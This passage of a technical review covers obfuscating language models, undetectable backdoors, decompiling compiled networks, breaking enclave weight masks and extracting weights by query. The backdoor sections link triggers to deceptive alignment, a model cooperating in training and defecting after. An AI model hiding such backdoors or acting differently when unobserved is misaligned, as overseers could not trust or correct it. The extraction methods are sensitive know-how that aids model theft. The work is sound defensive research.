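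The same three researchers named their assumptions in the title of a 2022 follow-up paper. One is that it's hard to solve linear equations when random errors have corrupted some of the answers. Another concerns a relative of the discrete logarithm problem, and the last concerns very simple generators of random-looking bits. None of these is proven, and a large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem and its relatives. Still, before the construction, a sceptic could reasonably doubt that iO existed at all, whereas the main objection now is the amount of computation it requires.

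### What it would cost to obfuscate a language model

*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025, last revised June 2026) says that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) "remains far from practical". Many schemes build iO out of functional encryption, which lets the holder of a particular key learn one function of some encrypted data and nothing else. The conversion is slow because the obfuscated program has to repeat the encryption procedure for every input bit. The paper's scheme replaces the repeated encryption with matrix multiplications, which the paper estimates makes the conversion at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster.

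Diamond iO removes one bottleneck, but the functional encryption underneath it is still far too slow. By the same estimates, the conversion now takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the total time needed to run the obfuscated program, so the whole run takes at least 10³³ times as long as the conversion. If the conversion took one nanosecond, the run would last about 30 million billion years.

The team has also built a partial version with much looser settings. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter from the Zero Knowledge podcast, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A function of four bits has only 16 possible inputs, so a 16-row table could list all its answers. Fifty gigabytes is roughly the size of the Gemma model with 25.2 billion parameters, at 16 bits per parameter.

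Even that file falls short of iO. In a 2025 talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop, Suegami said that the software encrypted only a key stored in the program, leaving the rest of the circuit unencrypted, and lacked the step that turns the scheme's weaker form of obfuscation into iO. Suegami added that one component could not be proven secure and that the security settings might have been too optimistic. Diamond iO also depends on newer assumptions than Jain, Lin and Sahai's. Researchers had recently found attacks on a version of one of them, but Suegami argued that design changes would prevent those attacks.

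Inputs are the hardest part to scale. The *Machina iO* roadmap from PSE, the Ethereum Foundation research group behind the project, set a target of at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026 and called this the "first practical iO beyond lookup-table scale". With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token takes about 15 bits, so 64 bits would hold a four-token prompt. A thousand-token prompt needs about 15,000 bits.

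Computing a single token also takes a circuit of more than a trillion logic gates. The Gemma model uses about 3.8 billion parameters for each token, each parameter is used in at least one multiplication, and a multiplication needs several hundred gates.

Comparing gate counts may make iO look less practical than it is, because an obfuscator might never have to process the whole model. The project's proposal, *MachinaIO* by Sora and Enrico, describes a known shortcut. The model would run under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Only a small program would need obfuscation. It would check a proof that the encrypted calculation was done correctly, then decrypt the answer. But the program has to take the proof as input, and suitable proofs are more than 10 kilobytes long, or over 80,000 bits. That is more than a thousand times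 the 64-bit target. The security proof also requires some settings to grow in proportion to 2ᴸ for an input of *L* bits. The team decided to ignore this requirement until it builds something for real use, reasoning that smaller settings don't necessarily allow an actual attack.

It's natural to ask whether some of this cost is unavoidable. Lu and colleagues, who first posted their paper in 2024 and published it in 2026, proved that some of it is, but very little. If a circuit has *s* gates and several outputs, an efficient iO scheme has to add on the order of

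$$\frac{s}{\log s}$$

gates. The proof assumes that some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no fast solution method, even a randomised one. (If they all had one, iO could be free.) For a trillion gates, and ignoring constant factors, the compulsory addition is about 2.5 per cent. The best known methods roughly double the size of a large program's description, plus a cost that depends on the length of the input. So the theorem rules out iO with almost no overhead, and leaves open the possibility of an obfuscated model only slightly larger than the original. The present expense comes from the constructions that people have found so far.

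Under the same assumption, Lu and colleagues also proved that no general method can obfuscate a small program while leaving the large table of data it reads in the open, if the size of the obfuscated program must not depend on the size of the table. No all-purpose obfuscator could therefore leave a model's weights in an ordinary file and protect only the code that reads them.

### Backdoors that survive inspection

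Obfuscation can also work against the person who receives the model. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently only on inputs containing a secret trigger. Kalavasis and colleagues describe a bank that buys a loan-scoring model from a consultancy. The model does well on all the bank's tests, but the consultancy could secretly sell applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval. The bank would like to know whether examining the model could rule this out.

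Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir began the formal study of this problem in 2022. They showed that a malicious supplier can add a backdoor to any model so that the bank, if it can only query the model, cannot feasibly find even one input on which the clean and altered versions differ. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), this result assumes only that one-way functions exist. The theorem sets no conditions on the architecture or the training, so it covers the networks that companies sell. It shows that a supplier could add such a backdoor on purpose, but gives no reason to think that training would produce one by accident.

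Their result for a bank that can read the weights is much narrower. It covers random Fourier features, an older technique that passes data through a layer of randomly chosen waves, and networks with one layer of random ReLU units. In both cases, an honest supplier would draw the random weights from a known distribution, while a dishonest one draws them from a different distribution. No efficient test can tell the two apart if a certain problem is hard to solve. Kalavasis and colleagues explain that for random Fourier features, the problem is continuous learning with errors. For the ReLU networks, it is sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of the many dimensions in a dataset.

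Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions. They have dozens of layers, and training has moved their weights far from their random starting values. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) identifies both limitations. The proof requires a known random distribution that could innocently explain the weights, and it doesn't have to deal with signals passing between layers. Several 2026 papers, including this one, try to extend the theory to deeper networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) targets image classifiers that are already trained.

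The same paper describes a weaker result for language models, from earlier work that built backdoors into transformers by writing cryptographic operations directly into the weights. No efficient attacker can trigger these backdoors without the secret, even with full access to the weights. An inspector might still notice something strange, because the construction doesn't completely hide its presence.

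Kalavasis and colleagues proved a far more general theorem by assuming that the supplier obfuscates the model before delivery. In what they call the "honest obfuscated pipeline", the supplier trains the network by any method, applies indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), and releases the result. If one-way functions and iO exist, a dishonest supplier can deliver a backdoored network that nobody can efficiently distinguish from one without a backdoor, even with its complete architecture and weights. Seeing several inputs that trigger the backdoor wouldn't help anyone make a new one. The version for language models also needs a way to hide a message in ordinary-looking text.

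The theorem assumes that obfuscation is a normal part of the pipeline, for instance because suppliers use it to protect their trade secrets and training data. If the bank expects readable weights and receives an obfuscated network, it will know at once that something is unusual. No developer can obfuscate a large model this way today, given the overhead described above, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". But the theorem implies that if strong obfuscation ever became practical, customers who accepted it would lose most of the benefit of holding the weights.

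A defender may be able to disable a backdoor that nobody can detect. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) note in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir also showed how a defender can turn a backdoored model into a clean one without finding the backdoor. That method works only if the model's behaviour changes smoothly as its input changes.

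### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Christiano and colleagues, then mostly at the Alignment Research Center, gave the defender an easier job. Their defender doesn't have to certify a model in advance. It sees the full model and one particular input, and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from some class, such as all circuits up to a certain size.
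2. Chance picks the trigger *x\** from the distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, each with probability one half, and says which.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker knew it before choosing *f*, they could start with a function that already treated that input strangely and make *f\** the normal one. The defender could not then tell which version had been altered.

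With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the class is, as measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension, but not otherwise.

The defender wins by relearning the function from scratch. The defender collects the model's answers on random inputs, trains a copy on them, and compares the copy's answer on the suspicious input with the model's. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 has at least an 80 per cent chance of missing it, in which case the copy learns only the normal behaviour. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, so an occasional contaminated copy does no harm.

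The same strategy gives a theorem about defenders with realistic computing power. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, whatever the distribution of inputs, an efficient defence exists for that class when ε is small enough. The theorem needs no cryptographic assumption, but under such assumptions even some networks with two hidden layers don't meet its condition. The networks that companies train could well be easier to learn than those specially built examples, since a learning algorithm produced them, but nobody has proved this.

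A defender doesn't always need learning to detect a backdoor. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, about one in a billion reaches a given leaf 30 checks down. A backdoor that changes very few answers has to involve a leaf that deep, either in the original tree or in the altered one. Random inputs hardly ever reach such leaves in an unaltered tree of moderate size, so the defender can flag any input that ends up that deep. This takes no more time than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it relies on how the model arrives at its answer, which a defender who could only query the model couldn't see.

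They also proved that no efficient defence works for all circuits of polynomial size, assuming that one-way functions and iO exist. The proof uses a pseudorandom function whose key can be "punctured" at one input. The punctured key still gives the right answer everywhere else, but reveals nothing about the answer at that input. The proof compares three obfuscated programs. The first uses the full key. The second uses the punctured key, with the missing answer written in. These two compute the same function, so iO makes them indistinguishable. The third is the same as the second, but with the wrong answer written in. To spot the error, a defender would have to know the right answer, which looks like a random bit to anyone with only the punctured key. So no efficient defender can tell the first program from the third, even when given the one input on which they differ, and its chance of winning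 the game stays practically at one half.

On its own, iO hides only differences between programs that compute the same function, but here, combined with other tools, it helps hide a difference in behaviour.

The theorem's implications for transformers are less clear. It applies to circuits whose depth can grow freely with input size. Christiano and colleagues left open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only logarithmically. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision computes each token with a circuit in this shallow class, so the theorem doesn't settle its case. If the transformer can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, it can simulate deeper circuits, and the impossibility result applies to such models as a class.

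Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it seems to be in training and to stop cooperating when it doesn't. In this analogy, the backdoor's trigger is any sign that training is over. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. They consider it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated informally, simply because its workings are hard to follow. No theorem establishes how well such accidental obfuscation would resist a determined reader.

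The analogy also leaves out an advantage that developers have. In the proof, a defender with the original, unpunctured key could easily spot the trigger. A developer looking for hidden behaviour might be able to use the training data and a record of the whole training process for the same purpose, but someone who has only downloaded the weights has neither.

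## Models shipped to users: decompilation and hardware protection

Provably secure obfuscation is far too slow for real models, so developers who put a model on a customer's device have to protect it in other ways. They can encrypt the file, compile the model into machine code, or run some of the calculation in a protected part of the chip.

Many developers ship models without protection. Models for phones usually ship as files in a standard format, such as Google's .tflite or Apple's .mlmodel. According to *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security on phones, such a file contains the model's structure and trained weights, and often other data such as its vocabulary. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) cites findings by Sun and colleagues that 41 per cent of apps with machine learning left their models unprotected, and that an attacker could still extract the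 models from 66 per cent of the rest. An automated tool called DeMistify extracted and reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, according to the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026).

Encrypting the file gives limited protection because the phone has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. An attacker can then copy them from memory, as Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TZ-LLM*.

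### What a compiler does to a network

Compiling a network makes it much harder to read. Before compilation, a network is a graph of standard operations called operators, such as convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes how a deep-learning compiler turns this graph into a program. The compiler first simplifies the graph, for example by merging neighbouring operators and precomputing anything that doesn't depend on the input. It then determines how the target chip should carry out each operation, including how to arrange the weights in memory. Finally, it generates machine code, in which each operator or merged group usually becomes one function.

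The compiled program has no labels such as "convolution" or "layer 12", and its code looks very different depending on the compiler. The image classifier VGG16 has 41 operators in its graph, and the Glow compiler turned the first convolution alone into dense, branching code. But every compiler has to preserve what an operator calculates, and a convolution has an exact mathematical definition, so a reverse engineer can look for that calculation however the code is arranged.

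A decompiler begins by working out which operator each function performs. Next it recovers the operator's settings. For a convolution, these include the stride (how far the grid moves at each step) and the padding (how many rows of zeros surround the image). The sizes of the data narrow them down, because an image of height *I*, a grid of height *K*, a stride *S* and padding *P* give an output of height

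$$O=\left\lfloor\frac{I+2P-K}{S}\right\rfloor+1$$

If a function uses a 7-by-7 grid to turn an image 224 pixels high into an output 112 rows high, the only plausible combination is a stride of 2 with padding of 3. Some settings appear as constants in the code. For example, a function that repeatedly multiplies by 0.020408, or 1/49, is probably averaging over a 7-by-7 window.

The decompiler then rebuilds the graph by tracking where the running program reads and writes data. Each function's output is another function's input, so this shows how the operators connect. The decompiler takes the weights from the memory that the functions read.

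Neural networks suit this kind of analysis better than most software. A word processor contains code that runs only when someone opens a particular menu, so an analyst who watches it run sees only the parts they happen to trigger. An ordinary neural network performs every operation on every input, so any valid input will do. Liu and colleagues needed only a meaningless image to analyze an image classifier. Mixture-of-experts models such as the 25.2-billion-parameter Gemma are an exception, because processing a single token leaves most of the model unused.

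### From DnD to NeuroDeX

*DnD* (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presented the first decompiler for neural networks that wasn't tied to one compiler or type of processor. It recovered networks from programs that two compilers produced for three types of processor, and it also worked on networks from real microcontrollers, the small chips inside appliances and sensors.

BTD, a decompiler that Liu and colleagues developed at about the same time, works only on code for the x86 processors common in PCs and servers, but it can handle heavily optimised code. It processed 65 programs in 60 hours. It recovered more than 100 million parameters from VGG, with an error rate below 0.1 per cent for one compiler and no errors for another. Almost all the recovered networks could be recompiled into programs that behaved identically to the originals.

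NeuroDeX, published in 2025, uses a general-purpose language model to read the code. Li and colleagues tested it on 96 programs compiled from 12 networks. For the 88 programs that hadn't been quantized, NeuroDeX identified about 98 to 99 per cent of operators correctly, depending on the compiler. Some mistakes needed fixing by hand. In one case the language model inferred a 17-by-17 window instead of a 13-by-13 one from the constant 1/169. After these corrections, the recovered networks were nearly identical to the originals.

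The compiler had quantized the other eight programs, rounding their weights to small integers to save memory. For these, the recovered network's top answer matched the program's 72 per cent of the time on average. The paper calls this "top-1 accuracy", but it measures agreement with the program, which is closer to fidelity. Agreement varied greatly between two methods of quantization. With one, it was at least 73 per cent for every network, while with the other it fell as low as 26.4 per cent. When the team took the correct structure and trained all the weights from scratch on the same 5,000 images, agreement never rose above 0.6 per cent, so nearly all of NeuroDeX's success came from what it read in the program.

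Li and colleagues also found a flaw in BTD's evaluation. BTD recognises operators with a trained classifier, and 57.9 per cent of its training data for the TVM compiler also appeared in its test data. When Li and colleagues retrained BTD without the overlap, it identified only 55 to 80 per cent of operators on average, depending on the compiler and version. These mistakes weaken the claim that BTD works automatically. Compilation still didn't keep the networks secret, because BTD recovered them once the researchers had corrected the mistakes, although it took much longer than NeuroDeX.

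NeuroDeX recovered networks that TVM had compiled with full optimisation. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes compiler optimisation as a significant obstacle to reverse engineering, particularly when TVM merges layers, which was true of older tools. Scrambling the machine code might stop NeuroDeX, but Li and colleagues say that deep-learning compilers don't offer this directly and that it could slow the model down.

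All of this evidence comes from small models. Most of NeuroDeX's test networks classify images, and the largest has 138 million parameters, about 1/180 as many as the Gemma model. The same tools may not work on a language model. Li and colleagues explain that attention breaks down into several smaller operators, which makes the structure harder to rebuild. They also say they know of no mature way to compile a language model into a standalone program. The software that runs language models usually loads the weights from a separate file. This setup hinders decompilation but hardly protects the developer, because anyone who can read the file already has the weights.

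### Why an enclave sends its work outside

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. On many phones it relies on Arm TrustZone, which divides the system into an ordinary side, for apps and the operating system, and a secure side that they can't read. Excluding the operating system matters because its core is large and prone to bugs, as *FlexServe* (2026) notes, and an attacker who takes control of that core can steal a model's weights while the model runs.

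A traditional enclave is far too small to decrypt and run the whole model inside it. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, give typical TrustZone memory as 16 to 64 megabytes. In Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, just one of the matrices in each layer takes 112 megabytes, or 224 in the number format that their calculation needs. The enclave also runs on the main processor, without the GPU or other accelerator that normally does the heavy arithmetic. Multiplying by that one matrix in each of the model's 32 layers would add more than two seconds per token.

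Designers therefore split the work. The enclave keeps the light operations, such as softmax, and sends the matrix multiplications to the accelerator. The device's owner can see everything the accelerator sees, so the enclave has to disguise the weights first. If *W* is a matrix of secret weights and *X* is the input to it, the enclave can add a secret mask *R* and remove its effect afterwards:

$$X(W+R)-XR=XW$$

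The accelerator calculates the first product, and the enclave calculates *XR* and subtracts it. If every entry of *R* is random, the mask hides the weights well. But Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, point out that calculating *XR* then takes as much work as calculating *XW*, so using the accelerator saves the enclave no work. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, either product takes about 16.8 million multiplications per token.

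A mask with a simple pattern takes much less computation. If every column of *R* is a multiple of the same secret column, the mask has rank one and the enclave needs only 8,192 multiplications. A mask of rank *r* combines *r* secret columns and needs *r* times as many multiplications. Published schemes use these low-rank masks and several other disguises that take little computation, each of which leaves some information exposed.

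| Change to the weights | What the enclave does to undo it | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the columns | Puts the results back in order | The contents of every column |
| Multiply each column by a secret number | Divides each result by that number | The direction of every column |
| Alter a small share of the entries | Subtracts the effect of those entries | Almost all the other entries |
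| Add a low-rank mask | Subtracts the effect of a few secret columns | Everything outside a few dimensions |

### How researchers broke the masks

Zhou and colleagues showed that the weight disguises in seven published schemes all use one or more of these four changes, and that even all four together leave the directions of the columns largely exposed. The schemes are designed for models that a developer has fine-tuned from a public one, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a disguised column still points in nearly the same direction as the public column it came from. Suppose a column in the public model is (3, 4), fine-tuning changes it to (3.1, 4), and the enclave multiplies it by 5. The accelerator receives (15.5, 20), which points less than one degree away from the original. Real columns have hundreds or thousands of entries, and two unrelated columns of that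 length are usually almost at right angles, so an attacker can easily match a disguised column to its public original.

They attacked five published schemes, and the combination of all four changes, on four models with 86 million to 1.54 billion parameters. The attacker had the public model, the disguised weights, and labelled examples amounting to no more than 1 per cent of the original training data. Against every scheme, the attacker's copy averaged about 90 per cent accuracy, close to the 91 per cent an attacker would have reached with the real weights. Training the public model on the same examples, without the disguised weights, would have reached only 62.5 per cent.

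Several schemes change their secret masks regularly, but Zhou and colleagues argue that this can weaken the protection. Each new mask hides the same weights in a slightly different way, so an attacker who collects several versions can compare them and work out what they have in common.

ArrowCloak, presented in 2025, was meant to solve the problem of exposed directions by adding a different multiple of one secret column to each column of weights, which changes every column's direction. Its designers argued that undoing this was as hard as learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations when the answers contain random errors. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that this argument was backwards. The designers had rewritten ArrowCloak's equations to resemble learning with errors, but they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak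 could also solve learning with errors.

A faulty proof doesn't make a scheme insecure, so Liu and colleagues also attacked the scheme itself. Every column contains some of the same secret column, so an attacker who analyses the whole matrix can pick out the shared part. Removing it leaves columns that again resemble the public model's. Across six combinations of model and task, the attack always matched at least 99.92 per cent of the columns correctly. The three recovered classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94 to 99.5 per cent of test inputs. The recovered image generators were less exact and got details such as backgrounds and accessories wrong. The attack didn't need to query the protected model, and took under 12 seconds for BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters.

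Using more secret columns strengthens ArrowCloak. With 64 columns, the copy of BERT-base still agreed with the original 95.5 per cent of the time. With 512, agreement fell to 48 per cent, about chance on this two-answer task. But the enclave then has to do about as much arithmetic as it would to run all the protected multiplications itself, which is also the problem with a fully random mask.

Zhou and colleagues propose a different repair, which mixes the rows and columns of each matrix together. In their prototype, its overhead is about the same as ArrowCloak's, and it reduced the average accuracy of the attacker's copy to 62 per cent, roughly what the attacker could achieve with only the public model and labelled examples. The repair protected a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 noticeably less well. The copy of that model scored 67 per cent on a sentiment task, compared with 51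 per cent without the disguised weights. Zhou and colleagues tested the repair only against their existing attack, which they hadn't adapted to it, and they say they offer no formal guarantee. ArrowCloak also seemed to work until someone designed an attack for it, so the repair needs to be tested against an attack designed for it before anyone relies on it.

Both attacks depend on a public base model. In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker is assumed to have the exact version the developer started from. Much of the information in the weights is then already public, and the secret is how fine-tuning changed them. Neither attack would work on a model trained from scratch if the developer never released a closely related model, because the attacker would have nothing to compare it with. Other attacks might still break the masks.

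### Reused noise

Saini and colleagues found a weakness that doesn't depend on a public model. Some schemes disguise the activations as well as the weights, so that the accelerator's owner can't discover the secret column order by watching the data. The enclave adds random noise to the activations before sending them out, then subtracts the noise's effect from the result. Calculating the effect of fresh noise takes a full matrix multiplication, as with a fully random mask. In a test with Llama-3 8B, a user would wait 187 seconds for the first token.

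A shortcut reduces this to 3.6 seconds. When the program starts, the enclave prepares a small set of noise vectors, for example ten, and calculates their effects. It then makes new noise by mixing the ten in random proportions. But every mixture lies in the same ten-dimensional space. After roughly ten samples, an attacker can identify that space and filter out the noise. Preparing more noise vectors only makes the attack take longer.

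Saini and colleagues tested the attack on simulated versions of the protocols, using matrices the same size as those in models ranging from Llama-3 8B to Llama-3.1 405B. Recovering one layer's secret order took about six minutes for the smallest model and 101 minutes for the largest. The reconstructed 8B model scored 82.34 per cent on a set of school maths problems, the same as the original. It ran about 13 times faster because it no longer needed the enclave.

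Zhou and colleagues' attacker queries the model for labelled examples, but otherwise only records what reaches the accelerator. This attack also requires feeding specially chosen values directly into the enclave's masking step, which isn't a demanding assumption when the attacker controls the machine. A related attack defeats a different protection, in which the enclave hides test calculations among the real ones to catch an accelerator that returns false results. Those tests also come from a small prepared set, so an attacker can learn to recognise them and tamper with everything else.

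### Protecting the whole model

All these masks are needed because the enclave is small and can't use the accelerator. TZ-LLM, a system by Wang and colleagues, removes both limits for language models up to the size of Llama-3 8B. It runs them entirely on the secure side of TrustZone, so the accelerator's owner never sees even disguised weights.

Permanently reserving enough secure memory would have taken 8 gigabytes from the rest of the phone, so TZ-LLM takes memory when the model starts and returns it afterwards. On its own, this would delay the first token by up to 11.6 seconds while the system frees the memory, then loads and decrypts the weights. TZ-LLM reduces the delay by loading later layers while it computes earlier ones, which works because a language model uses its weights in a predictable order. To use the accelerator safely, the secure side takes control of it for each protected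 job. This needs only about 1,000 lines of trusted code because the ordinary operating system still handles scheduling and power.

On a small development board, TZ-LLM took 5 to 28 per cent longer to produce the first token than a similar system without protection, and generated later tokens 1 to 5 per cent more slowly. These delays are small compared with the 52-fold delay from fresh noise, which suggests that masking may be unnecessary for phone-sized models if manufacturers build the required support into their devices.

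Data centres can use the same approach, called confidential computing, for larger models. A bank might want to run a developer's model on its own servers to keep its documents private, while the developer wants to keep the weights from the bank. According to Saini and colleagues, recent server processors from Intel and AMD can protect tens of gigabytes of memory, which is enough for many language models, but they are still slow at the arithmetic. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs extend the protection to the accelerator. The attacks on masked weights don't apply to these GPUs, because the weights no longer leave protected hardware. Zhou and colleagues exclude them from their analysis and note that this protection depends on particular hardware and firmware, which many consumer devices lack.

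The remaining risk is that the hardware leaks information. A side channel is a physical trace of a calculation, such as its timing, power use or memory traffic, that reveals something about the data. Zhou and colleagues list several demonstrations on neural networks. DeepSteal recovered weights with Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. The Hermes attack used the traffic between a computer's main processor and its GPU. HyperTheft targeted the weights of networks inside enclaves by observing patterns in encrypted memory, so encryption alone doesn't rule out this kind of leak. These experiments involved particular chips and networks, and don't show that anyone could extract a large language model from a data-centre GPU.

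Most of the work on enclaves sets such leaks aside. Saini and colleagues assume a perfect enclave, which strengthens their result because the scheme fails even when the hardware works. The same assumption limits a defence. Wang and colleagues don't consider side channels or physical attacks on memory, which TrustZone doesn't encrypt, and they expect future hardware and other techniques to deal with these problems. Until then, TZ-LLM protects a model from an owner who takes over the phone's software, but not necessarily from one who opens the case and connects equipment to the memory.

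Even an enclave that leaked nothing would have to return outputs for the user's queries, and for some networks those outputs alone are enough to recover the weights.

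## Recovering exact weights by querying a network

Someone who can only query a network can never pin down its weights completely. Swapping units is one way to change the weights without changing the outputs, and rescaling them is another. Here is a network with one input and one ReLU unit, written in two ways:

$$2\max(0,\,3x-6)=3\max(0,\,2x-4)$$

Both versions output 0 until *x* reaches 2 and then rise with a slope of 6. Someone querying the network can find the bend at *x* = 2 and measure the slope, but they can't determine from any number of queries whether the network multiplies the input by 3 and then by 2, or by 2 and then by 3.

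### Weights that no query can tell apart

The same trick works on any ReLU unit in a larger network. An engineer can multiply the unit's incoming weights and its constant by any positive number, then divide its outgoing weights by that number. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) describes this symmetry along with a second one, reordering the units within a layer. A layer of 16 units can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. These symmetries don't protect the developer, because an attacker who recovers any one version has a network that behaves identically to the original.

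Some weights stay hidden because the network accepts only a limited range of inputs. If the network above accepted only inputs between 0 and 1, it would always output 0, and a querier couldn't tell that it contained a unit. If it accepted only inputs between 3 and 4, the unit would always be active, and the network would compute 6*x* − 12, a straight line without the bend where the unit becomes active.

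Transformers have further symmetries. Each attention layer has several "heads", which separately compute how much weight to give each token. A head scores a pair of tokens using two weight matrices, but only their product affects the output, as Kim and Kim (2026) point out in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*. If two heads score tokens identically, a querier sees only the sum of their contributions, and can't detect either head if those contributions cancel out.

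A querier who sees only the winning label learns even less. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give the same label as logits of 50, 30 and 10, or of 105, 103 and 101.

Apart from such symmetries, a network's function often determines its weights. Abad and colleagues credit Fefferman with proving this under suitable assumptions, when the function is known exactly. An attacker has only a limited number of answers and limited computing time, so they also need a practical way to compute the weights from those answers.

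### What the bends give away

ReLU networks are vulnerable because each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network acts as a weighted sum of its inputs, and a few queries reveal its slopes. When one unit switches, the slopes jump by an amount that depends on that unit's weights.

Suppose a unit computes max(0, 3*x₁* + 4*x₂* − 5), and the network adds twice the result to its first output and subtracts the result from its second. The unit switches on when the input crosses the line 3*x₁* + 4*x₂* = 5. At that line, the slopes change by

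$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6&8\\-3&-4\end{pmatrix}$$

Both rows are multiples of (3, 4), so the attacker learns that the incoming weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. The position of the line gives the constant on the same scale. Abad and colleagues show that the change in slopes has this form whenever exactly one unit switches, however many layers the network has. They also use the repetition between rows to average out rounding errors.

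The jump doesn't show on which side of the line the unit is active. The functions max(0, *z*) and max(0, −*z*) differ only by *z*, which has no bend, so their bends look identical. The attacker has to determine the active side, known as the sign, for every unit. Once they know the first layer, they can calculate the second layer's inputs and look for its bends, then repeat the process for each later layer. Any error in an early layer carries over into the later ones.

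Cryptographers were drawn to the problem because it resembles breaking a cipher. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) explain in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that many ciphers, like neural networks, alternate linear and nonlinear steps. The network's weights correspond to the cipher's secret key.

### From imitation to exact weights

Early attacks imitated models without recovering their weights. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues queried models with chosen inputs and trained substitutes on the answers. Three years later, Milli and colleagues showed how to recover a two-layer ReLU network almost exactly if the service revealed the network's slopes. Jagielski and colleagues then showed that an attacker could instead estimate the slopes from the outputs for neighbouring inputs.

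In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treated the task as a code-breaking problem. According to Abad and colleagues, this approach gave results 220 times more accurate than those of Jagielski and colleagues, with 100 times fewer queries. But it found the signs by trying every combination, and a layer of 64 units has about 18 billion billion of them.

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues found the signs in polynomial time, which means the work grows like a fixed power of the network's size rather than exponentially. Their example network had eight hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of 256 units each, and about 1.2 million weights.

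That figure overstates how complete the attack was. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Normal Alignment*, note that the work on signs assumed the attacker already knew all the earlier layers and the current layer's weights except for their signs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, found that existing methods for recovering those unsigned weights failed after the third hidden layer. Their improvements extended practical recovery to eight layers. Rounding errors were the main remaining limit when each step depended on the one before.

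The 2023 method relied on ReLU's sharp bends, so it couldn't handle networks that use a smooth activation function instead. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither using a smooth function nor keeping the function secret is effective protection. Most attacks also assume that the attacker knows the number and size of the layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) aims to remove that assumption.

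### When the attacker sees only a label

Many classifiers return only a label, such as "dog" or "cat". Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that earlier researchers considered this a defence, because their attacks needed the numerical scores used to choose the label.

However, the bends can still be detected. If every possible input is a point in space, a surface separates the "dogs" from the "cats". In a ReLU network, this surface is made of flat pieces, like folded paper, with a crease wherever it meets the boundary at which a unit switches on or off. An attacker can find points where the label changes, use them to map the flat pieces on either side of a crease, and work out the unit's weights from their angles.

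Chen and colleagues' attack took exponential time. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues claimed a polynomial-time method in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), but Ito, Miura and Todo disputed the claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). The polynomial-time claim relied on every unit being equally likely to be on or off. Real networks can contain units that are almost always on, and the attacker may need exponentially many attempts to see one of them switch off. Ito, Miura and Todo proposed a workaround that produces a copy that works as long as those units stay on.

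Finding the signs was also less reliable than it had seemed. The 2024 method decides each unit's sign by a vote over many creases. When Tang and colleagues tested it on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 64 units, individual votes were right only 52 to 57 per cent of the time. Correcting the mistakes could take 2⁵² (about 4.5 quadrillion) guesses. Their own method, combined with an existing technique, got all 512 signs right. But this test again assumed that the attacker knew the earlier layers and the unsigned weights, and the researchers calculated the angles of the surface directly from the model's parameters.

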